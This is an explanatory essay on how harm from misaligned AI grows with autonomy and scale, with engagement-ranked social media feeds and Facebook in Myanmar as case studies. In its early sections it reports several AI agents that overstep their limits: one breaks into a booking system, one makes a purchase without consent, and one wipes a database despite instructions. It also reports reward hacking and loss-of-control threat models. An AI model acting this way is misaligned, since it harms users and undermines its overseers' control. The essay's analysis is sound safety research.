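# Contained and catastrophic AI failures: how the harm from misalignment grows with autonomy and deployment

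## The claim that today's AI failures are costly but contained

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives their designers or users intend. The first difficulty is that designers can rarely write down everything they want from a system, so they give it a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. A social media company that wants satisfied users may train its feed to collect clicks, and a laboratory that wants a truthful chatbot may train it to earn the approval of human raters. Clicks and approval correlate with satisfaction and truthfulness up to a point. Beyond that point, a system that pursues the proxy is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its designers or users intend.

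Many researchers hold that misaligned systems are already in wide use, and that the damage has been real but limited. They add that the limit may not last. Set out as premises, the claim runs:

1. Deployed AI systems already pursue objectives that differ from what people want.
2. The harm has stayed limited because these systems can do little, because they work badly in situations unlike their training, or because people can notice a failure and correct it.
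3. These limits weaken as systems act more on their own and as more people and firms deploy them.

If these three premises are right, familiar kinds of fault could do much more harm in future than they do now. The premises don't show that the harm would be catastrophic, because it could come entirely from a growing number of small accidents. The case for catastrophe also requires single failures to grow so large that people can no longer stop them in time.

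Anca Dragan, a roboticist who had joined Google DeepMind about a year earlier to work on AI safety and alignment, stated the claim briefly in an October 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). She described a sequence in which developers infer a goal that is not quite what people want and deploy an AI agent that pursues that goal well, and the agent then changes the world in ways nobody wanted. Today, an AI agent is usually a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Dragan said of this sequence, "It's happening right now, except for two things."

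Her first reason was that the things AI systems could do were "not that big of a deal", so the consequences were small. Her second was that systems could not yet pursue their flawed goals very well in new situations. Her examples were accordingly mild. Raters like a few emojis, so training produces a model that puts emojis in everything. A model switches language halfway through. In one test she asked a model whether, if improving people's lives were too costly, it would merely make them think they were happy. It answered no when she asked for an explanation and yes when she asked for only a yes or no, though she remarked that this is just text.

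Both reasons describe weaknesses in the systems of 2024. Developers didn't build these weaknesses in as safeguards, and they have a strong commercial motive to remove them, since customers pay for agents that can do more and handle the unexpected. Dragan herself sketched how a coding model might outgrow both.

The remaining limit in the second premise, human correction, comes from an older source, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning and argued that the subject could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent machines. They listed growing autonomy among the trends that could amplify safety problems. They wrote that systems that only output a recommendation to a person, such as speech systems, have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems that directly control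 something, such as an industrial process, can cause harm "in a way that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee".

A person has to decide to act on a recommendation before it has any effect, so they can stop a bad one. But this protection works only if the person checks the recommendation and can see what is wrong with it. A social media feed only recommends, yet nobody reviews the items before they reach users, and no user sees what the feed shows everyone else. The contrast between recommending and acting is therefore more convincing for a single output than for the sum of a system's effects.

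### Misalignment, incompetence and misuse

Not every harmful AI system is misaligned, and researchers define the terms differently. Dragan divides the threats into misuse, systemic risks, accidents and "optimised misalignment". She defines an accident as a case where people give an AI system power over consequential decisions and it causes a bad outcome without aiming at one. Amodei and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include harm from a badly chosen objective.

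"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the difference between misalignment and incompetence with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Suppose the designers reward the robot for an environment free of messes, and it covers the messes with material it cannot see through. The robot has met its objective, but the objective was wrong. This is reward hacking, a form of misalignment in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Now suppose the designers chose the right objective but trained the robot only in offices, and it uses its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. This failure is incompetence, and better training data would help. Better data would not stop the first robot from hiding messes, because a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

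Misuse is different because the harm comes from the user's intention. If someone asks a language model for help making a chemical weapon and the model gives it, the model has done what the user intended.

Around 2015, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards, because nothing in the robot would represent the fact that people care about such things. By 2024, she could ask Gemini, Google's language model, about this case and get a sensible answer. She now worries that the model contains this knowledge but is trained to pursue something else. Human feedback is one cause. In her example, a user asks an agent to book a table at a full restaurant, and the agent breaks into the booking system and overwrites another diner's reservation. The user sees a reservation and approves, so the feedback rewards the break-in.

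As AI systems become more capable, they make fewer mistakes through incompetence, but a system with the wrong objective also pursues it more effectively and in more places. A falling error rate is therefore good evidence about incompetence but rather weak evidence about misalignment.

The cause of a failure can be hard to establish. OpenAI's agent Operator once bought goods for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before making purchases. The agent may have put finishing the task ahead of following the user's instructions, or it may have misread the request, and the purchase alone doesn't show which.

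### What counts as contained and what as catastrophic

Here, a failure is contained if its harm is limited in extent and people can stop it, even if it is costly or nobody can fully repair it. A catastrophic failure brings mass casualties, damage on the scale of a national disaster, or a lasting loss of human control. "Contained" describes how far harm spreads, so a car crash that kills one person is a contained failure even though the harm is serious.

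Two dimensions, severity and persistence, make the definitions more exact. Both come from *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both keeping the system from taking further harmful actions and halting any process it has already started. The study compares interruption to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, which is different from standing the fallen ones up again. If an agent deletes a file in one second and then does nothing more, the harm has low persistence, even if the file can't be recovered.

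On this basis the study distinguishes three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Severity and persistence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain; losses below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent wipes a company's database after instructions to change nothing (a real event) |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering; hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl (imagined) |
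| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction (imagined) |

Most contained failures are deviations, while bounded and strict loss of control are catastrophic. These categories match only loosely, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a companion to the study, calls the taxonomy approximate.

Stix and colleagues got the $1.4 billion threshold by adjusting a 2011 figure from the US Department of Homeland Security for inflation. The department had listed events serious enough to count as national-level, and its threshold for a cyberattack on data was a loss of $1 billion. The same list used $100 million for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and attacks on physical infrastructure, so Stix and colleagues chose the highest threshold available. An AI failure that cost $500 million would therefore count on their scale as a deviation, which covers "some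 harm or inconvenience", even though an equally costly hurricane would be a national-level event on the government's list.

To learn what researchers mean by loss of control, the team reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate a cost. All 12 were above the threshold, with costs from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight were bounded and four ended in extinction. The team judged that no real AI failure had reached that level by November 2025, which directly supports the second premise as of that date.

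The team could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same economic figure for both severity and persistence. As a result, their graph does not show the difference between a severe but brief event and a milder one that is very hard to stop. Containment depends on this difference, so it makes sense to assess severity and persistence separately in each case. A failure may also look contained only because its damage has not happened yet. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be gradual, so that nobody can say at the time when control was lost.

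Two American states have written a threshold for catastrophe into law. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people;
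- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

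The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the same in substance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Accounts that predate the final version can be misleading. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, for instance, gives an earlier test of "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured.

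These laws count harm to people as well as money, which Apollo's line does not do directly. An incident that killed 60 people and damaged no property would meet the legal threshold. The thresholds are a useful measure of size, but the laws apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so software that ranks a feed or drives a car would ordinarily fall outside them. The requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" matters even more. A system that slightly harms each of a hundred million people in separate sessions may never cause one incident that meets the threshold, however large the total harm.

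Both states also require developers to report some failures well short of catastrophe. If loss of control of a model kills or injures even one person, it is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A simple account of how harm grows

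The third premise is that limits on harm weaken as autonomy and deployment grow. A simplified formula shows how this happens. It is meant to separate the causes, not to forecast harm.

expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure

harm per failure = damage per minute × minutes until stopped × share that cannot be restored

In a hypothetical example, a firm's customers use its agent a million times a month. The agent fails once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times a month. Each failure does $100 of damage a minute for 20 minutes before someone stops it, and the firm can restore half of what was lost, so each failure costs $1,000. The total harm is $100,000 a month.

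A year later, the agent's failure rate has halved to one in 20,000 uses, but the number of uses has grown tenfold to ten million. The agent now fails 500 times and causes $500,000 in harm, five times the earlier total. To keep the total steady, the firm would have had to cut the failure rate to a tenth of what it had been. No single customer would notice a problem, because each use is safer than it was the year before.

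So far only deployment has changed. Suppose customers also start leaving the agent running overnight, and a failure goes on for eight hours before anyone sees it. The time to stop a failure rises from 20 minutes to 480, and each failure costs $24,000. With 500 failures, the monthly harm is $12 million, 120 times the original figure, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes per use.

Autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person approving each step. It mainly affects how long a failure takes to stop. The damage per minute depends more on what the system can reach. Stix and colleagues divide this into affordances, the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings, and permissions, the authority to use them. They advise operators to restrict both to what the task requires. An agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot delete the records,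 whatever its objective. The share of the damage that cannot be reversed depends largely on preparations unrelated to AI, such as backups.

The formula assumes a steady rate of damage, but real harm may come all at once or speed up. It counts restored losses as harmless, though a company that gets its data back after a week has still gone a week without it. For a death, the share that cannot be restored is always 100%. The formula also treats its factors as independent, and they may not be. People probably watch a reliable agent less once they trust it, so a lower failure rate could lengthen the time to stop.

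The most serious omission is the difference between many contained failures and one catastrophe. Five hundred failures a month at $24,000 each make an expected harm of $12 million a month. So does a 1 per cent chance each month of a single failure that costs $1.2 billion. The firm could insure against the small failures and carry on, but the single large one would pass the property threshold in California's law. Because expected harm is the same in both cases, a rise in it does not show which of the two is becoming more likely. Small failures can also turn into a large one through common-cause failure, in which many copies of a system fail together because they share a fault or meet the same condition.

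One widely used measure of how fast autonomy is growing is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The latest reading on its chart with a usable bound, from May 2026, is at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

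In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. It also described its June 2026 figures as not robust. The earlier values make the trend clear enough, but the current level is uncertain.

A time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, not its autonomy in the sense that matters for the formula. It is set at a success rate that few employers would accept, and it is expressed in human working time, although a model may do the same work much faster. The time to stop a failure depends on how long operators leave a system alone and whether anyone is in a position to notice when it goes wrong. A longer horizon tempts operators to leave the system alone.

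## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed only ranks posts, but it does so for every user, each time they open the app. Leaked documents, lawsuits and field experiments have also made feeds one of the better documented cases of a system with a proxy objective.

### How platforms rank a feed

Feeds used to be chronological, so a user saw the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Platforms now typically rank posts by predicted engagement, in four steps:

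1. The platform collects posts it could show a user, from accounts the user follows and often from others.
2. A machine-learning model predicts how likely this user is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it, commenting on it or sharing it.
3. The platform multiplies each predicted chance by a weight, which sets how much that response counts, and adds up the results.
4. The feed shows the posts with the highest totals first, and the user's responses become data for later predictions.

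As a formula:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

In April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). All ten are user actions rather than the user's opinion of the tweet.

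Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric, or MSI, shows how a company chooses the weights. Engagement on Facebook was falling, and in December 2017 the company quickly drew up a plan to rank its News Feed by MSI, according to internal documents described in CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook launched the metric in early 2018. Gizmodo recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented it as a way to favour personal connections.

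Under the new metric, a like earned a post 1 point. A reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15, according to an internal note described by KEYT, a Californian television station. A text comment earned 15 to 30 points depending on its length, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Emojis, including the angry face, had carried extra weight since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021).

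Facebook based these numbers on experiments, not on asking users which interactions they found meaningful. In the experiments, some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and Facebook used the results to predict how many additional posts people would write. In practice, an interaction counted as meaningful if it tended to make people post more.

To see what these weights do, suppose a comment earns 15 points and Facebook's model makes the following predictions for one user and two posts.

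| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction emoji | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55 |
| A provocative post about race | 5% | 8% | 6% | 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.35 |

The provocative post goes to the top, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. The formula has no term for whether a comment is friendly or furious. (The real metric also took into account how close the two people were, which the example leaves out.)

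Something like this seems to have happened. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti blamed the new metric, as The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents.

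About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook, and that the angry emoji dominated many pages. Nieman Lab, covering the findings, cautioned that such material might have risen regardless of the algorithm. Facebook defended the change and blamed older partisan divisions, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Peretti's complaint and NewsWhip's figures cannot establish whether the change was responsible, because nobody observed the same months without the new metric.

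By September 2020 Facebook had cut the weight on reaction emojis to between 0 and 2 points. So people could correct the formula, but it took them more than two years. In the example, the provocative post would still rank first even if reaction emojis had zero weight, scoring 0.95 to the other post's 0.45, because most of its score comes from comments.

Whether the feed was misaligned depends on which intentions it is judged against. It fell short of the personal connection that Zuckerberg promised. But the company also wanted to stop engagement from falling, and the feed may have served that purpose just as its designers intended.

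### Why pushing harder on a proxy can backfire

The provocative post ranks higher because the formula leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such an omission must eventually do more harm than good.

Their model describes the world as a list of quantities that people care about. For a content recommender, they use four: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value rises with each quantity, but a constraint represents users' limited attention, so beyond a certain point more of one quantity means less of another. The designers give the system a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and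 falls.

The main theorem shows that this pattern is no accident. Take any level of true value, u, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually bring true value down to u or below, whichever quantities the proxy counts, if four conditions hold:

- The proxy leaves out at least one quantity and never changes.
- The system keeps raising the proxy as far as the constraint allows.
- A quantity that the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.
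- For every u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Where it fails, designers could find an incomplete proxy that a system can optimize to the limit without lowering true value. The condition tends to hold when each quantity brings diminishing returns, or when increasing it requires giving up more and more of the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the process settles in one state, every quantity left out of the proxy will be at its minimum there.

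An example with two quantities shows why. Let x be engagement and y be something the proxy leaves out, such as the user's peace of mind. True value is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy is x alone, and x + y cannot exceed 10.

| State (x, y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start (2, 2) | 2 | 1.39 |
| After using up the spare room (8, 2) | 8 | 2.77 |
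| After taking nearly everything from y (9.9, 0.1) | 9.9 | −0.01 |

Between (2, 2) and (8, 2), the system can raise x without changing y, and users are better off. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. The final increase in x improves the proxy by about a quarter but leaves users worse off than they were at (2, 2). Someone who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

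The lower y can fall, the worse the final outcome. At y = 0.01, the true value is −2.30, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero. If something prevents y from falling below 0.5, the system ends at (9.5, 0.5) with a true value of 1.56, which is much worse than at (8, 2) but better than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy leaves out. In the example, y would stay at 2 and the system would stop at (8, 2). This is hard in practice because designers would need to protect many things they have not listed.

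The other remedy is for people to review the results regularly and change the proxy so that it always counts what matters most then. At (8, 2) they would tell the system to raise y instead, and could stop it at (5, 5), where true value reaches its maximum of 3.22. The proof that regular review leads to improvement also assumes that the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly relative to how fast people react. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off at once. The assumption about speed formalizes the concern about whether people have time to stop the system.

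Real feeds break several of the theorem's conditions. Facebook changed its proxy. A ranking system can't raise engagement without limit, because it can only reorder posts that people have written. Miserable users can leave, which limits their own losses. This limits harm to other people less, since someone who enjoys a hostile argument is unlikely to leave just because it makes public life worse.

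The theorem therefore gives a good reason to distrust an incomplete proxy under strong optimisation, but finding out how far a particular feed has moved from (2, 2) towards (9.9, 0.1) requires measurement.

### What the experiments found

Milli, Dragan and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that each user's engagement-ranked timeline would have shown, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

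The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary). Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Users' ratings | Difference from chronological timeline |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, whichever side the author opposed | +0.24 |
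| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, so engagement was a somewhat useful proxy. For political tweets, however, ranking by engagement did worse than showing the latest ones. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform, and a company that relied on those tests alone would have missed the problem.

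The team also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common as before. Stated preferences are therefore also an incomplete proxy, and feedback from chatbot users has a similar weakness.

Participants gave these ratings right after reading, so the ratings can't show whether the feelings lasted. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

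Lasting effects are harder to find. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users engaged less and the political content in their feeds changed substantially, but the team detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes (summarised in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

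Bagchi and colleagues disputed what this meant in a 2024 letter to *Science*, pointing out that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. The ranked feed in the comparison may therefore have shown less misinformation than usual, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of the ordinary algorithm. Their objection makes the null result less certain, but it is not evidence that the ordinary algorithm changes attitudes.

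Gauthier and colleagues found another reason to be careful with that result: taking an algorithm away from people who have used it for years is a different test from giving it to people who have not. They ran both tests on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About three quarters had used the ranked feed beforehand.

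Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on had these effects, compared with staying put:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

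The shift was 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off for the other group had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither change affected partisanship, hostility between parties or users' well-being.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It promoted conservative content, and users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. Switching to a chronological feed stopped the ranking but didn't undo those follows, so the activists' posts kept appearing.

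This is good evidence that some effects persist, but not proof. The team never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and those who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from those who had kept the default. Whether a shift to the right counts as harm depends on one's politics. The result matters for containment because users' opinions moved in a direction they hadn't asked for, and turning the algorithm off for seven weeks did not visibly move them back.

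In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues found that ranking can influence hostility between parties. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 users, moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down. Showing fewer such posts made users about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more made them colder by a similar amount. A chronological feed has plenty of hostile posts too, so comparing it with a ranked feed is a blunt way to detect this influence, and the unchanged hostility doesn't rule it out. The result suggests that a platform could reduce some of the hostility by ranking differently, without deleting anything.

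### Small and correctable, or diffuse and poorly measured

One could conclude from these experiments that feeds do little harm, since the effects on attitudes are mostly around a tenth of a standard deviation and, on X, did not extend to partisanship or well-being. The remedies are also easy to apply. Facebook changed a few ranking weights, X offered a chronological feed, and Piccardi's team had an effect with a browser extension.

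A small effect can still change many people's views. If the result for X carried over to a million new users of the ranked feed, about 55,000 more of them would come to consider the Trump investigations unacceptable. No user could tell whether they were one of the 55,000, so nobody would have reason to complain.

A bigger problem is that the experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they cannot detect how ranking changes what people post. Peretti complained about this effect, because a publisher that depends on Facebook traffic has to make what the formula rewards. Once enough publishers do so, a chronological feed fills with the same material, and comparing it with a ranked feed understates the algorithm's influence. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that ranking gradually shapes whom people follow.

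The small effects are therefore credible as measures of how individual adults change over a few weeks. The effect on a whole society remains unknown. It could be large, but the lack of a measurement is not evidence of its size, and people who blame feeds for political polarisation still have to show that feeds cause it. Facebook's role in Myanmar is a reason not to assume that the harm is always mild.

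The measured harm from these feeds is mild but long-lasting. The company could have stopped it at any time by changing the ranking formula, but outsiders did not know the formula's weights until employees' documents leaked, so they could not easily press for a correction.

### The trials over addictive design

These experiments recruited adults and looked mainly at political attitudes. Thousands of American lawsuits concern children's compulsive use of social media. The plaintiffs claim that companies deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive, and that this led to anxiety, depression and eating disorders.

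The first verdict came in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction, Jury Awards $6M* reported that half of the award was punitive and that the jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. Both companies said they would appeal. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

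There has been no second verdict in Los Angeles. The next trial was to cover two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. TikTok and YouTube settled with them weeks beforehand, Meta settled with K.D.B. after jury selection had begun, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on 2 November. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people, and Meta said it would continue to defend itself in court, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). About 9,800 personal injury cases are pending, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027.

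In the largest legal outcome so far, Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Novak Jones says the deal is worth up to $18 billion, but $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Florida rejected the deal as insufficient.

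For children, Meta also agreed to put a hard cap on daily use, stop push notifications during school hours, limit features such as like counts, and check ages more strictly. These measures put limits around the feed rather than giving its ranking formula a better objective.

The $17 billion settlement is far above the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use to separate deviations from loss of control, but classifying the case by the settlement would be a mistake. A settlement reflects what a company might lose in court and what it will pay to avoid a trial. This one covers years of conduct towards millions of children, and nobody calculated it from the damage that feeds caused.

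The verdict is also weak evidence about ranking in particular, because the jurors considered one woman's history and a combination of features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters as well as algorithmic recommendations. Settlements add little, since they end a case before a jury can weigh the evidence. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that the settlement terms in the second Los Angeles case are confidential.

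If the plaintiffs are right that the companies sought compulsive use, the systems did what their owners wanted, and a more accurate measure of the owners' wishes would not have protected the children. The lawsuits would then be evidence about how outsiders can force a company to change its objectives. That process has been slow. K.D.B. says she joined most of the platforms at about nine, and she was 18 when the companies settled with her.

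## Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacre, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west. For years beforehand, the military, Buddhist nationalists and ordinary users had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. This case is the strongest challenge to the idea that the harm from feeds stays contained, because if Facebook's ranking helped bring about the killing, software that only ordered posts contributed to a genocide.

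### How Facebook became the internet

In 2009 fewer than 1 per cent of Myanmar's 50 million people had a smartphone or an internet connection at home. The state had controlled communications for decades, and people relied heavily on rumour. The country began to open up in 2011 and then liberalised its phone market. By January 2018 it had about 20 million internet users and about 20 million Facebook users, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that BSR, a non-profit organisation, wrote for Facebook.

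Most phones came with Facebook installed, and shop owners often set up the customer's account. Government departments had Facebook pages even when they had no website. Many users did not know how to use a browser or an email account and found it hard to tell news from made-up stories.

Facebook had no staff in Myanmar. BSR found that civil society groups had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. One interviewee said Facebook took real action only after four years of such calls, when a letter from these groups attracted attention.

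The company also had few people who could read the posts. In August 2018, a year after the massacres began, it reported 60 Myanmar-language reviewers, or about one for every 330,000 users. That November, Facebook policy manager Warofka (2018) put the number at 99 in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*.

Software did little to make up for the shortage. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found only 13 per cent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar, though this rose to 63 per cent by the third quarter of 2018. These figures don't include hate speech that it missed. Most Burmese text used an encoding called Zawgyi instead of Unicode, the international standard. This made hateful posts harder to detect automatically and harder to report. People also tended to copy and paste posts instead of using the share button, so removing the original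 could leave many copies online.

### The violence of 2017 and Facebook's late response

The army launched its campaign in response to a series of attacks on security posts by a militant group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in its response. The court estimated that the campaign killed about 10,000 Rohingya and found that the burning destroyed all or part of 392 villages, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). About 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

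Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the armed forces in 2017, is now Myanmar's president. His government says the army was fighting insurgents, and his spokeswoman called the ruling unfair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026).

In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing and the military's television network. It also removed 52 pages and 18 accounts. Some of the pages had posed as independent sources of news and opinion while promoting the military's messages. The pages and accounts had almost 12 million followers in total, according to CyberScoop, though this figure may count some people more than once. Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'*, 2018).

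### What the inquiries found

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, made the best-known statement about Facebook's role. He told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. He explained that it had contributed to acrimony and conflict "within the public", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). This is a claim about public hostility and does not mean that Facebook determined whether the army attacked.

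The mission's report, published that August, was more cautious. It described how people had used Facebook to spread hostility towards Muslims, the Rohingya and activists. It called the platform "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective". The mission did not determine how far the posts had led to violence, and it asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

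For its November 2018 assessment, BSR visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR used a UN framework under which a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or only be linked to it through its products. Under this framework, a company should stop causing or contributing to a harm, but its duties are less definite if it is only linked to one.

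BSR put Facebook in the "linked" category for hate speech and incitement because users wrote the posts and broke Facebook's rules. The rating applied mainly to future risks. BSR said that it had not conducted an audit or a fact-finding mission, and that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised the assessment for avoiding the hard questions that the UN mission had raised.

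BSR's reasoning is also flawed because it accounts for who wrote a post but not for who decided to put it at the top of someone's feed. By that logic, no ranking formula could contribute to incitement as long as users wrote the posts.

In its reply, Facebook agreed that it hadn't done enough before 2018 to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Warofka also announced that the company would show violent and dehumanising comments to fewer people while reviewers checked them, and would do the same for sensational posts. These measures suggest that the company thought its own distribution of posts affected how far they spread.

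Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity*, published in September 2022, responded to the UN mission's request for an examination and went furthest in blaming ranking. Amnesty concluded that Meta's algorithms had "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence, and that the company had "substantially contributed" to the harm to the Rohingya. Amnesty argued that this contribution, a category BSR had rejected, made Meta responsible for compensating survivors.

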